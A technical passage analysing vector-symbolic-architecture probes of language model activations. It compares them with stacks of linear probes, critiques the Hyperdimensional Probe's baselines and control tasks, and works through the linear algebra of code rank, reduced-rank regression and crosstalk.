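A probe can be accurate because of the information in the key alone. Suppose the encoder's constant $b$ is the sum of 100 bound pairs of countries and currencies, with MAP vectors of length 4,096. Unbinding $b$ with *Mexico* gives *peso* a score of 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. The highest score among 3,000 wrong concepts should be near 0.55, so the probe would name the right currency nearly every time without using the activation. A simple way to check for this is to run the probe with the correct keys but replace every activation with the average activation.

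A key that the probe computes from the activation itself breaks the reduction. If the key is $Rh$ for some learned matrix $R$, MAP unbinding multiplies two functions of $h$:

$$s_k(h) = \sum_i f_{k,i}\,(Rh)_i\,(Ah)_i = h^\top R^\top \operatorname{diag}(f_k)\, A\, h.$$

The score is quadratic in the activation, so doubling the activation multiplies the score by four. A quadratic score can be as simple as $h_1 h_2$, which is positive exactly when $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign. No linear probe can detect whether the signs match, and the network may never have computed it.

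Often the probe replaces $Rh$ with the closest vector in a codebook. The activation space then divides into regions, one for each key, and the probe is linear inside each region. The midpoint test will detect this if the two activations lead to different keys. A doubling test will not, because doubling the activation leaves it in the same region if the probe has no constants.

### Does the probe decode in several rounds?

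Unbinding needs a known key. If neither member of a bound pair is known, the probe has to search for both, and the usual method is a resonator network. *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations* (2024) gives the example of a hypervector that binds a shape, a colour and a position. The network starts with a guess for each. To update the shape, it multiplies the hypervector by the current guesses for colour and position, compares the result with every shape in the codebook, and forms a new guess from the codebook vectors, weighted by their similarity. In the common form with +1s and −1s,

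$$\hat a \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\!\big(X_a X_a^\top (z \circ \hat b \circ \hat c)\big),$$

where the columns of $X_a$ are the codebook vectors for shapes. It then updates the colour and the position in the same way, and repeats until the guesses stop changing.

Each guess depends on the hypervector, so it is a key decoded from the activation, and every round adds another nonlinearity. When all factors but one are known, the computation is linear again, because a single unbinding recovers the missing factor, as *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) notes.

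If the encoder is linear, a linear classifier can still pick the best-matching combination of shape, colour and position when all the factors are unknown. The dot product of the hypervector with each combination's code is linear in $h$, so the classifier has one row per combination and picks the highest score. *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) gives the number of combinations as $M^F$ for $F$ codebooks of $M$ vectors each, so three codebooks of 100 vectors would need a million rows.

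A resonator network avoids this enumeration, and when it settles on the best-scoring combination, it gives the same answer as the linear classifier. However, it may not find that combination. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) found that the network converges to the correct solution with high probability as long as the number of combinations stays within its capacity, but convergence is not guaranteed. A deterministic resonator network can also cycle through the same wrong guesses forever. An analyst should therefore report how often the search failed, since those failures are not evidence about the activation.

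Other probes decode one role, subtract the decoded pair from the hypervector, and go on to the next role. If the probe has decoded filler $\hat k$ for role 1, the scores for role 2 become

$$f_k^\top U_2 (Ah + b) - f_k^\top U_2\, g_{1\hat k}.$$

The first term is the old linear score. The second is a constant that depends on which filler won. The probe therefore has the same directions as before, with up to $K$ different sets of constants. If the pair codes are orthogonal the second term is zero, and subtraction changes nothing. Its only use is to remove crosstalk. (A probe that first estimates from $h$ how strongly the pair is present, and subtracts that much of it, also changes the directions.)

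### The Hyperdimensional Probe

The Hyperdimensional Probe of Bronzini and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and since revised, is the most developed VSA probe for language models. Its main task uses analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", in which the model receives everything except the last word. The corpus has 114,099 analogies across 52 domains, including currencies, past tenses and doubling numbers.

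The encoder's input comes from the last token's activations in the second half of the model's layers. For each prompt, k-means sorts these layers into five groups with similar activations, and the probe adds up the five group averages. This sum would be linear in the layers' combined activations if the grouping were the same for every prompt. Because the grouping can change, the sum is only piecewise linear, though the clusters consistently group adjacent layers.

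The encoder is a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters, depending on the language model. It has nonlinear activation functions and layer normalization inside and a tanh at the end, so it fails the first two checks.

The probe also fails the check on role vectors because it has none in the usual sense, and uses the concepts themselves as keys. For each prompt, Bronzini and colleagues tried the concepts in the text and their combinations as keys, then kept the key whose result best matched the in-context or target concepts, with a cosine threshold of 0.1. In 80% of cases, the chosen key was the third word of the analogy, such as *Mexico*.

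This selection depends on the hypervector, the text and the correct answer. A probe that tries several keys and keeps the best match to a list containing the answer has several chances of being right. The effect is probably small here, since the same key gave the best match so often. Always unbinding with the third word would remove the problem and turn the probe into one with outside keys.

For a fixed key, the Hyperdimensional Probe's dot-product scores are linear readouts of 4,096 learned nonlinear features, so the reduction to linear probes does not apply to the probe as built. The scores also do not show that a pair such as Mexico and peso has its own direction in the language model.

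Bronzini and colleagues also trained an encoder on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its targets are sums of concept vectors that are not bound to roles, so this version is a multi-label classifier on nonlinear features, with a random vector for each class.

### What the algebra compresses

The codebook's 2,996 concepts form about 4.5 million unordered pairs. A linear probe with a separate row for each pair would need 18 billion weights on an activation with 4,096 entries. The VSA needs only one random vector of length 4,096 per concept, about 12 million fixed numbers, and computes the code of any pair with one element-wise multiplication.

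These codes are also distinct enough to use. If a clean hypervector contains two pairs and its entries are rounded to +1 and −1, its cosine with each correct pair is about 0.5, while the best wrong pair should reach only about 0.08 by chance. An analyst can therefore test for any pair without extra work, although the encoder may not be able to produce that pair's code from an activation.

The saving comes with a loss of information about order. Element-wise multiplication is commutative, so *Mexico* bound to *peso* and *peso* bound to *Mexico* are the same vector, and the probe cannot distinguish key from value. Addition is also commutative, so the analogies "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" and "peso : Mexico = krone : Denmark" have identical hypervectors. The analyst must know the prompt to identify *peso* as the target. Applying a fixed permutation to the second member of each pair before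 binding would preserve the order within pairs.

### What the results can and cannot be credited to

On held-out analogies, the encoder's output has a cosine of 0.89 with the correct hypervector for the best model, Llama 3.1. A null model with randomly permuted inputs reaches 0.50, which sounds high for vectors of this length but is probably a product of the target format. The null model outputs nearly the same negative number in every position. If three quarters of the target entries were −1, a constant vector of −1s would score exactly 0.50 and get the reported 75% of entries correct. Taking the sign of a sum of two pairs and sending ties to −1 gives that proportion.

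For the main experiment, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the prompts ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"). The probe retrieved the target in 83% of cases on average. They compared it with direct logit attribution, which converts activations from intermediate layers into scores over the model's own vocabulary, and with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to split activations into many rarely active features. The autoencoders found the target among their ten most active features in 46% of cases. The other figures are shares of prompts on which the method's first answer was the target:

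| Language model | Model's own next word | Direct logit attribution | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 69% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 59% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 53% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 87% |

Only the Hyperdimensional Probe trained on the correct answers. That alone could explain much of its lead, with or without a VSA.

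The gap between the first and last columns could arise because the language model represents the answer but fails to output it, or because the encoder learned from its training data that *Mexico* in a prompt about currencies goes with *peso*. For Llama 4, independent evidence supports the first explanation. The model output a blank space in 76% of cases, and logit attribution, which has no training data to memorize, found the target in 77%. There is no such support for GPT-2, where logit attribution found the target in 30% of cases and the probe found it in 69%. One would also expect an encoder to fill in answers when it is well trained and the language model is small, as is the case here.

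Neither the main text nor the appendices train a linear encoder, or a direct classifier on the same activations. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder is a supervised probe, but argue that comparison with non-VSA probes would require fundamentally different approaches. This is not a convincing reason to leave them out. The inputs and the labels already exist, and a direct classifier needs only a different output layer. Four probes would separate the two effects:

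| | One score per concept | VSA code |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear map** | linear probe | linear encoder with unbinding |
| **Three-layer network** | same network, 2,996 outputs | Hyperdimensional Probe |

Comparing the two columns shows what the code contributes, and comparing the two rows shows what the nonlinear network contributes. The direct classifier's final layer has about 12 million weights instead of 17 million, so any advantage it had would not come from being larger. For a fair comparison, every probe should get the same information about the prompt, so if the VSA probes unbind with *Mexico*, the direct classifiers should also receive *Mexico* as an input.

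Another baseline would isolate the effect of binding by keeping the network and the vector length of 4,096 but giving each pair an unrelated random vector instead of the product of its two concept vectors. If this probe does as well on pairs seen in training, the product structure was not helping on those pairs, and any advantage would have to appear on pairs missing from training.

### Control tasks for a nonlinear encoder

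*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In a control task, the analyst gives each word type a random label, uses the same label wherever the word occurs, and trains a new probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the network under study cannot represent them, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may be relying on memorization.

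Bronzini and colleagues cite this paper in support of two control tests they ran on Llama 3.1. Feeding randomly permuted activations to the trained probe reduced retrieval from 89% to 8%, and unbinding with concepts unrelated to the prompt reduced it to 10%. These tests rule out a probe whose constants store every answer, because the right key would retrieve *peso* from such a probe even if the activation were meaningless. But they are not control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because they don't train a new probe on random labels. An encoder that detects *Mexico* in the activation and supplies *peso* from its own weights would pass both tests.

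The paper calls this risk probe-induced learning and offers two further defences against it. One is that the test prompts are worded differently from the training prompts. This guards against memorizing sentences, but it works less well against memorizing pairs, because both sets of prompts contain the same concepts. An encoder that still detects *Mexico* in the new wording can still add *peso*.

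The other defence is that the encoder learns an indirect target, a hypervector, whereas ordinary supervised probes learn the features themselves. This seems weak because each combination of pairs has one fixed hypervector, so a network that can memorize the answer can also memorize its hypervector. Bronzini and colleagues concede that they "cannot directly quantify the effectiveness of these strategies". They also report that in about 2% of prompts the probe returned a concept that goes with the key in some other domain, which they attribute to memorized associations.

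A proper control task for this probe would be easy to build. The experimenter would keep the prompts and their activations but assign every key a random partner in each domain, so that *Mexico* in a currency analogy always goes with, for example, *limousine*. They would then build the hypervectors from these false pairs, train a new encoder of the same size, and test it on the reworded prompts. If it retrieves *limousine* nearly as often as the original retrieves *peso*, the 83% is not evidence that the language models represent the answers. If it fails, the case that they do becomes much stronger. Repeating the test with a linear encoder would show how much of the capacity to memorize comes from the original encoder's hidden layers, since a linear map with thousands of inputs can also memorize a good deal.

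## How to tell which sets of linear probes the VSA form can express

Every encoder $A$ gives a stack of linear probes $W = GA$, but for some trained stacks $W$ and pairs of codebooks, no encoder $A$ gives the same scores.

### The column-space condition

Each column of $W$ lists how strongly one entry of the activation affects each of the $mK$ scores. $W$ equals $GA$ for some encoder $A$ exactly when every column of $W$ lies in the column space of $G$, which is the set of all weighted sums of the columns of $G$. If $W = GA$, each column of $W$ is such a sum, with weights from the matching column of $A$. Conversely, if each column of $W$ is such a sum, its weights can be used as the matching column of $A$, which gives $W = GA$. The vector of the linear probes' constants must also lie in this space.

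One can test this numerically by computing $GG^+W$, where $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$. This projects the columns of $W$ onto the column space of $G$. If the result equals $W$, the encoder $A = G^+W$ reproduces the stack. Otherwise, this encoder minimizes the squared error, and $W - GG^+W$ is the part of $W$ that no encoder can reproduce.

If $D$ is at least $mK$ and the pair codes are linearly independent, the column space contains every list of $mK$ numbers. Then $GG^+$ is the identity, and $A = G^+W$ reproduces any stack $W$. If $D$ is smaller than $mK$, the column space has at most $D$ dimensions, so the VSA form cannot express some stacks. The VSA probe is then less expressive than a set of linear probes, and it is never more expressive.

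### A case that fails

Take MAP binding with $D = 2$, roles $r_1 = (1,1)$ and $r_2 = (1,-1)$, and fillers $a = (1,1)$ and $b = (1,-1)$. In the order role 1 with $a$, role 1 with $b$, role 2 with $a$, role 2 with $b$, the pair codes are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Filler $a$ in role 1 has the same code as filler $b$ in role 2, so the two get the same score whatever the encoder. If the encoder's output is $(z_1, z_2)$, the probe picks $a$ for role 1 when $z_2$ is positive and for role 2 when $z_2$ is negative, so it can never pick the same filler for both roles.

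A pair of ordinary linear probes has no such difficulty. Suppose that role 1 contains $a$ when $h_1$ is positive, and role 2 contains $a$ when $h_2$ is positive. A stack that captures this, and its projection onto the column space of $G$, are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad GG^+W = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

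The closest VSA probe uses only the difference $h_1 - h_2$, so all four of its scores are 0 for the activation $(1,1)$, while the linear probes detect $a$ in both roles.

### When random codes are independent

With 3 roles and 1,000 fillers, a VSA builds 3,000 pair codes from 1,003 vectors, so it is not obvious that the codes can be linearly independent. For MAP, $G$ is the Khatri–Rao product of the two codebooks. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that this product has full rank with probability 1 if $D = mK$ and all entries are drawn independently from continuous distributions.

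The determinant of $G$ is a polynomial in the codebook entries, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so the proof needs only one codebook for which the determinant is nonzero. To construct one, divide the $D$ positions into $m$ blocks of $K$. Let $r_j$ have ones in block $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $f_k$ have a one at the $k$-th position of every block and zeros elsewhere. Each bound pair then has a single 1, at a position where no other pair has one, so $G$ is the identity matrix.

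The same argument works for HRR. If $r_j$ has a single 1 at position $jK$ and $f_k$ has a single 1 at position $k$, counting from zero, their circular convolution has a single 1 at position $jK + k$.

Vectors of +1s and −1s need more care because their distribution is discrete. With two roles, the role vectors agree at some positions and disagree at the others. Each group of positions can add at most $K$ to the rank of $G$, so each needs at least $K$ positions for all $2K$ columns to be independent. If $D$ is exactly $2K$, the split must be even, which happens in only about 1.8% of random draws when $K$ = 1,000. At $D$ = 2,200, the codes fail to be independent only about once in 50,000 draws. An analyst should therefore make $D$ somewhat larger than $mK$ and compute the rank of $G$, rather than rely on $D \ge mK$.

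At most $D$ codes can be linearly independent, whichever vectors are chosen. Bronzini and colleagues write that MAP can theoretically encode $2^D$ orthogonal, independent elements, but $2^D is only the number of distinct length-$D$ vectors of +1s and −1s. At $D$ = 4,096, their 2,996 concept vectors can be independent, but the codes of the 4.5 million possible pairs cannot. If their encoder were linear, the scores of 4,096 pairs with independent codes would determine the scores of all other pairs.

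Such a restriction need not reduce accuracy much. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Ganesan, Gao et al., 2021) replaced the output layers of neural networks with fixed random HRR codes, on tasks where each input has a few correct labels out of a very large set. This made the output layer up to 99.55% smaller, often with similar or better accuracy, although the method still performed poorly with 670,000 labels. The codes could not reproduce every possible list of scores, but a classifier only has to score the few correct labels above the rest.

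### What a softmax makes unnecessary

Most probes pass the $K$ scores for a role through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to all $K$ scores changes neither the probabilities nor which score is highest, so only the differences between scores matter. The $K - 1$ differences between any one score and the rest determine all the others.

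Adding the same number to all $K$ scores for a role doesn't change the softmax output, so the column-space test should ignore such shifts. To remove them, one subtracts the average of each role's $K$ rows from each of those rows, in both $W$ and $G$, and then applies the test. After this centering, $G$ has rank at most $m(K-1)$, so $m(K-1)$ dimensions can be enough. This lowers the number of dimensions from 192 to 128 for Othello, but only from 3,000 to 2,997 for the sentence example. The reduction doesn't apply to a probe that uses the raw scores, for example to compare them with a threshold.

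The choice of codes matters as well as the dimension $D$. In the failing example, $m(K-1)$ is 2, which equals $D$, but the centered codes all lie on one line. Changing filler $b$ from $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ fixes this. The codes become $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ for role 1, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ for role 2. The probe now selects $a$ for role 1 when $z_1 + z_2$ is positive and for role 2 when $z_1 - z_2$ is positive. An encoder can set these two quantities independently, so the VSA probe can match any pair of linear classifiers with two classes each.

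### The rank of outer-product codes

For a TPR probe, the rank of $G$ follows directly from the codebooks. Let $R$ be the matrix with the $m$ role vectors as rows and $F$ the matrix with the $K$ filler vectors as rows. The code of a pair contains every product of an entry of $r_j$ with an entry of $f_k$, so

$$G = R \otimes F, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(G) = \operatorname{rank}(R)\,\operatorname{rank}(F).$$

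The Kronecker product $R \otimes F$ replaces each entry of $R$ with that entry times the whole matrix $F$. Its singular values are the products of each singular value of $R$ with each singular value of $F$, and counting the nonzero ones gives the rank formula. *Low-Rank Approximation, Adaptation, and Other Tales* (2024) proves the formula in a similar way.

With fixed vectors, a TPR probe can reproduce every stack only if $R$ has rank $m$ and $F$ has rank $K$, which requires $d_r \ge m$ and $d_f \ge K$. With a softmax, the centered filler vectors need only rank $K - 1$. For Othello, the minimum sizes are then $d_r = 64$ and $d_f = 2$, at which Lee and colleagues call their probe full-dimensional. They explain that each square can then have its own two-dimensional vector, so the probe only reparameterizes the linear probes. Another version of their probe binds separate vectors for the board's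 rows and columns. Its full-dimensional sizes are 8, 8 and 2, whose product is 128, the same as $64 \times 2$.

The formula also shows when a TPR imposes no constraint. Zhang and McCoy choose role vectors with more dimensions than there are roles, so that exact unbinding is possible. In one experiment, their sentences have three roles and 82 possible fillers (77 occupations and 5 verbs). The role vectors have 4 dimensions and the filler vectors have 128. A TPR probe with these vectors would have 512 dimensions for 246 role-filler pairs. It could reproduce any stack of linear probes, so high accuracy would not indicate that the pairs share any structure.

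Element-wise binding keeps only some of the columns of $R \otimes F$, so the resulting matrix can have much lower rank. In the failing example, both codebooks have rank 2, so the outer product would give four independent codes, but MAP gives only two. *Low-Rank Approximation, Adaptation, and Other Tales* also proves that the rank is at least the larger of the two codebook ranks, provided no position is zero throughout a codebook. The failing example attains this minimum. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) gives a less extreme example, where two full-rank matrices produce a 6 × 6 Khatri–Rao product of rank 5.

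### Why a long random code shares nothing

The encoder has $D \cdot d$ parameters and the stack has $mK \cdot d$. For example, if OthelloGPT is probed with random MAP codes of length $D$ = 4,096, with 64 roles, 3 fillers and $d$ = 512, the encoder has 2,097,152 parameters, about 21 times as many as the 98,304 in the stack.

All 64 squares use the same encoder, which looks like parameter sharing. But most of the encoder has no effect on the scores. $G$ has only 192 rows, and any change to $A$ that $G$ maps to zero leaves every score as it was. If the codes are independent, such changes form a space of

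$$(4{,}096 - 192) \times 512 = 1{,}998{,}848$$

dimensions. Subtracting this from 2,097,152 leaves 98,304, one effective parameter for each weight in the stack. Each of the 192 directions can be anything, whatever the other 191 are. A long random code therefore shares no parameters between roles or fillers, even though it uses many more of them.

The probes share parameters only if there is a bottleneck, meaning that $D$ is below the threshold for reproducing every stack. The directions must then satisfy some linear relations, so data about one square can constrain the probe for another. The smaller Othello TPR probe shares parameters because it has 104 dimensions, which is below the softmax threshold of 128.

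### Fixed and learned bottlenecks

Random codes determine these relations before the analyst has seen any data. In the failing example, row 1 of $W$ had to equal row 4, and row 2 had to equal row 3. For random MAP codes with $D < mK$, the projection $GG^+W$ keeps, on average, a fraction $D/(mK)$ of the stack's squared weights, as long as $G$ has rank $D$. With 96 dimensions for the 192 Othello directions, half of the squared weights would be lost on average. This average is the same for every stack, however regular, because the codes do not depend on the stack.

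Learned codes can adapt to the stack, but how much this helps depends on which matrices $G$ the codebooks can form. The table gives the number of trained parameters for each kind of code and the number of dimensions it would need to cover every possible stack in the sentence example ($m$ = 3, $K$ = 1,000, $d$ = 512). It leaves out the small saving from the softmax.

| Source of $G$ | Trained parameters | Dimensions needed |
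|---|---|---|
| Fixed codes | $Dd$ | 3,000 |
| Learned TPR vectors | $Dd + m d_r + K d_f$ | 3,000 |
| Learned MAP vectors | $D(d + m + K)$ | between 1,016 and 1,536 |
| Any matrix $G$ | $D(d + mK)$ | 512 |

If $G$ can be any matrix, 512 dimensions are enough because $G$ can equal $W$ and the encoder can be the identity. For learned MAP vectors, the lower figure comes from counting parameters, because a probe with fewer than 1,016 dimensions has fewer free parameters than $W$ has weights. The upper figure is $m \cdot d$, one dimension for each combination of a role and an activation entry. With that many dimensions, the filler vectors can store all 1,536,000 weights of $W$. Such a probe has a VSA form, but its learned codebooks are only a copy of $W$.

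Learning the TPR vectors doesn't reduce the size needed to express every stack, but a stack with the right regularities can be expressed with much smaller vectors. The exact test uses two arrangements of the weights in $W$. The $m \times Kd$ role matrix has one row for each role, containing all of that role's weights, and the $K \times md$ filler matrix has one row for each filler. A TPR probe with learned vectors can reproduce $W$ if and only if the role matrix has rank at most $d_r$ and the filler matrix has rank at most $d_f$.

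### The relation to reduced-rank regression

When $G$ can be any matrix, the problem is reduced-rank regression, which statisticians have long studied. It predicts many outputs from the same inputs with a linear map whose rank may not exceed a chosen number. *Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) credits Anderson with the first detailed study, in 1951, of regression with linear constraints on the coefficient matrix. The analyst knows these constraints in advance when the VSA codes are fixed, but has to estimate them in reduced-rank regression.

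Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026) show in *On Reduced Rank Regression* that a matrix has rank at most $D$ exactly when it can be written as a product with inner dimension $D$. Any such product has rank at most $D$, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix of rank at most $D$ into one. A linear probe with a bottleneck of width $D$ and no restriction on $G$ is therefore equivalent to a stack of rank at most $D$. VSA codes also require the rows of $G$ to be bound pairs, so with learned codes the probe is a restricted form of reduced-rank regression.

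For squared error, reduced-rank regression has an exact solution, which Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, derive in three steps:

1. Fit the full stack $W$ by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute its predicted scores for all the training activations, and find the $D$ directions in score space along which these predictions vary most.
3. Make these directions the columns of $G$, and project the stack onto them, which gives $GG^+W$.

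The last step is the projection that also gives the best encoder for fixed codes, except that the data now determine $G$. A probe trained with a softmax and cross-entropy has no such formula, but it can express the same matrices.

Fitting each output separately, as a stack of linear probes does, can work better than forcing the outputs through a shared bottleneck. If the true directions have no linear relations, the bottleneck causes errors that no amount of data will remove. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it calls separate regressions "clearly sub-optimal" for ignoring correlations between outputs. The benefit of a bottleneck also depends on how the model is fitted. When Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain from 111 in another, held-out accuracy was best at rank 4, but it kept improving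 up to rank 7 when they also penalized large weights.

Wu and Pillow show that training the full stack and then keeping only the largest components of its SVD can keep the wrong ones. Suppose one score is $2h_1$ and another is $h_2$, and $h_2$ has nine times the variance of $h_1$. The SVD depends only on the weights, so at rank 1 it keeps $2h_1$ and discards $h_2$. Reduced-rank regression keeps $h_2$, which accounts for 9/13 of the variance in the scores. The two methods agree if the activations vary equally in all directions, which is unlikely in a trained network. Lee and colleagues truncated the SVD of their trained stack to get a low-rank baseline for the TPR probe. Truncation can understate what a low-rank probe achieves, so a stack trained under the rank limit from the start would have been a fairer comparison.

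## What training on hypervector targets does to the fitted probes

A VSA probe and a stack of linear probes often have different training targets, even when they can compute the same scores. Each linear probe in the stack learns to indicate whether one pair is present, while a VSA encoder often learns to reproduce the hypervector that the correct pairs would give. This difference matters very little for a linear encoder trained by least squares, because the fitted VSA probe is the ordinary regression probe followed by a fixed mixing of its scores.

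### Least squares on bundled targets

Let $t$ be a list of $mK$ zeros and ones that marks which pairs are present in an input. For "The dog chased the cat", $t$ has three ones among its 3,000 entries. The target hypervector is the bundle of the codes for the pairs that are present, $y = G^\top t$.

Put the training activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the lists $t$ in the rows of a matrix $T$. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Fitted to the zeros and ones, it gives the ordinary stack

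$$\hat W = T^\top X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The targets enter this formula only once, as a factor on the left. To fit the encoder instead, we replace $T$ with $TG$, whose rows are the target hypervectors:

$$A = G^\top T^\top X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} = G^\top \hat W.$$

If the probe then scores pairs with the same codes, its scores are

$$GAh = GG^\top \hat W h.$$

The mixing matrix $GG^\top$ depends only on the codebooks. The data affect the scores only through $\hat W$, which is the same stack the analyst would have fitted without VSA.

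Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, applies this linearity to problems where each example belongs to one class and each class has a code of +1s and −1s. He shows that one can compute the coded classifier's outputs without training it, using one-vs-all classifiers (one per class, each separating it from the rest). If all pairs of class codes have the same dot product, the two methods make identical predictions. Rifkin's lecture does not cover bundles of role-filler pairs, but extending the argument to them only requires replacing $T$ with $TG$.

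In *Multi-Label Prediction via Compressed Sensing*, Hsu, Kakade and colleagues (2009) train regressors on random projections of the label list for inputs with several labels, the same kind of target as a bundle. They prove that a perfect linear predictor of the labels gives a perfect linear predictor of the projected labels. For an imperfect predictor and Gaussian projections, the squared error grows by a factor of at most $1 + O(1/\sqrt{D})$ with high probability.

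The codes from the earlier example with $D = 2$ show how mixing can change an answer. There, filler $a$ in role 1 had the same code as filler $b$ in role 2, and $b$ in role 1 had the same code as $a$ in role 2. Suppose the regression probe gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in role 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 in role 2. It picks $a$ both times. After division by $D$, the mixing matrix adds together the scores of pairs that share a code:

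$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&1\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9\\0.1\\0.8\\0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1\\0.9\\0.9\\1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The VSA probe still picks $a$ for role 1 but now picks $b$ for role 2.

The equivalence also holds for a codebook with 4.5 million possible pairs. Fitting 4,096 regressions, one for each entry of the hypervector, gives exactly the same encoder as fitting 4.5 million regressions, one for each pair, and then multiplying by $G^\top$.

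### How large the crosstalk is

For MAP codes of +1s and −1s, we divide the scores by $D$, which gives the mixing matrix $GG^\top/D$. The entry for two pairs is

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D} r_{j,i}\,f_{k,i}\,r_{j',i}\,f_{k',i}.$$

It equals 1 on the diagonal. With random codebooks, each off-diagonal entry behaves like the cosine of two random vectors, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$.

Suppose $D$ = 4,096, four pairs are present, and the regression probe is perfect, so it outputs 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others. The score of an absent pair is then the sum of four off-diagonal entries, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4/4{,}096} \approx 0.03$, compared with a signal of 1. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) expresses the same result as a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{N/M}$ for $M$ items in $N$ dimensions,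 which is 32 here.

This much noise hardly ever changes the answer. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) prove a bound on the cosines between role-filler pairs that holds for all pairs at once. With four roles, 1,000 fillers and $D$ = 4,096, their bound implies that fewer than one random codebook in a million would misread even one clean bundle.

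The outputs of a real regression probe are less clear-cut. For outputs $\hat s = \hat W h$, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about $\|\hat s\|/\sqrt{D}$. Suppose *dog* scores 0.30 and *cat* scores 0.27 for the subject role, and $\|\hat s\|$ is 0.8. The noise in the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so roughly one random codebook in twenty would reverse their order. The VSA probe and the regression probe should therefore disagree mainly when two scores are close, and the mixing does not systematically correct mistakes.

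These errors also repeat across roles. When two pairs share a role, the role entries in the sum cancel, so the cosine between the pairs equals the cosine between their filler vectors. If *dog* and *cat* happen to have similar vectors, the probe mixes their scores in every role, so an analyst should repeat the experiment with several codebooks.

Crosstalk is larger in short codes. Rifkin used regularized least squares to compare random codes with one-vs-all classifiers on a soybean dataset with 19 classes. The codes had 43 entries, so the typical cosine between two codes was about 0.15. The error rate was 8.0% with the codes and 6.1% with one-vs-all. This is consistent with crosstalk, but the difference comes from only seven of the 376 test examples.

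One way to reduce crosstalk without longer codes is to multiply the encoder's output by the pseudoinverse of $G^\top$. If the pair codes are linearly independent, this returns $\hat W h$ exactly, so the VSA probe becomes the ordinary ridge probe and has no crosstalk.

The other way is to use a sparse decoder such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which Hsu and colleagues analyse. It finds the code that best matches the hypervector, fits all the codes chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the fit, and repeats with what remains. Their guarantee requires the cosine between any two codes to be at most $0.1/k$ when $k$ pairs are present. For four pairs the limit is 0.025, and 3,000 random pair codes would need about 40,000 dimensions to meet it. The decoder may well work with fewer. But it also assumes that few labels are likely given the input, so it is better suited to an activation that identifies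 the subject than to one that leaves hundreds of words possible.

### Errors that more dimensions do not remove

VSAs have a reputation for tolerating noise, and for independent noise they deserve it. Thomas and colleagues show that the amount of independent Gaussian noise per entry that decoding can withstand grows roughly with $\sqrt{D}$, because such noise averages out in a dot product. A linear encoder's mistakes are different:

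$$Ah - y = G^\top(\hat W h - t).$$

They are sums of pair codes, and a longer hypervector contains just as much of them.

An encoder can therefore have high element-wise accuracy and still get many analogies wrong. Bronzini and colleagues report that their encoder gets the sign of 94% of the hypervector's elements right, and they call the remaining 6% negligible because VSAs tolerate noise. They are right if the errors are independent flips. But replacing *peso* with a wrong currency changes only about 25% of the elements of a two-pair target with ties set to −1, so an encoder that was perfect on 76% of the analogies and gave a wrong currency on the other 24% would also average 94%. Only the retrieval results can distinguish independent flips from wrong currencies.

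### Exact unbinding in a TPR

In a TPR, $G = R \otimes F$, where the rows of $R$ and $F$ are the role and filler vectors. If the probe unbinds with the role vectors themselves, the mixing matrix is $RR^\top \otimes FF^\top$, so the readout for one role includes contributions from fillers bound to any other role that is not orthogonal to it.

If the roles are linearly independent, the rows of $U$ can instead be exact unbinding vectors, so that $UR^\top$ is the identity. The scores become

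$$(U \otimes F)(R \otimes F)^\top \hat W h = (UR^\top \otimes FF^\top)\,\hat W h = (I \otimes FF^\top)\,\hat W h.$$

With the identity matrix, one role's scores don't contribute to another's. The scores of fillers within a role still mix through $FF^\top$, unless the filler vectors are orthonormal or the probe also uses exact unbinding vectors for them.

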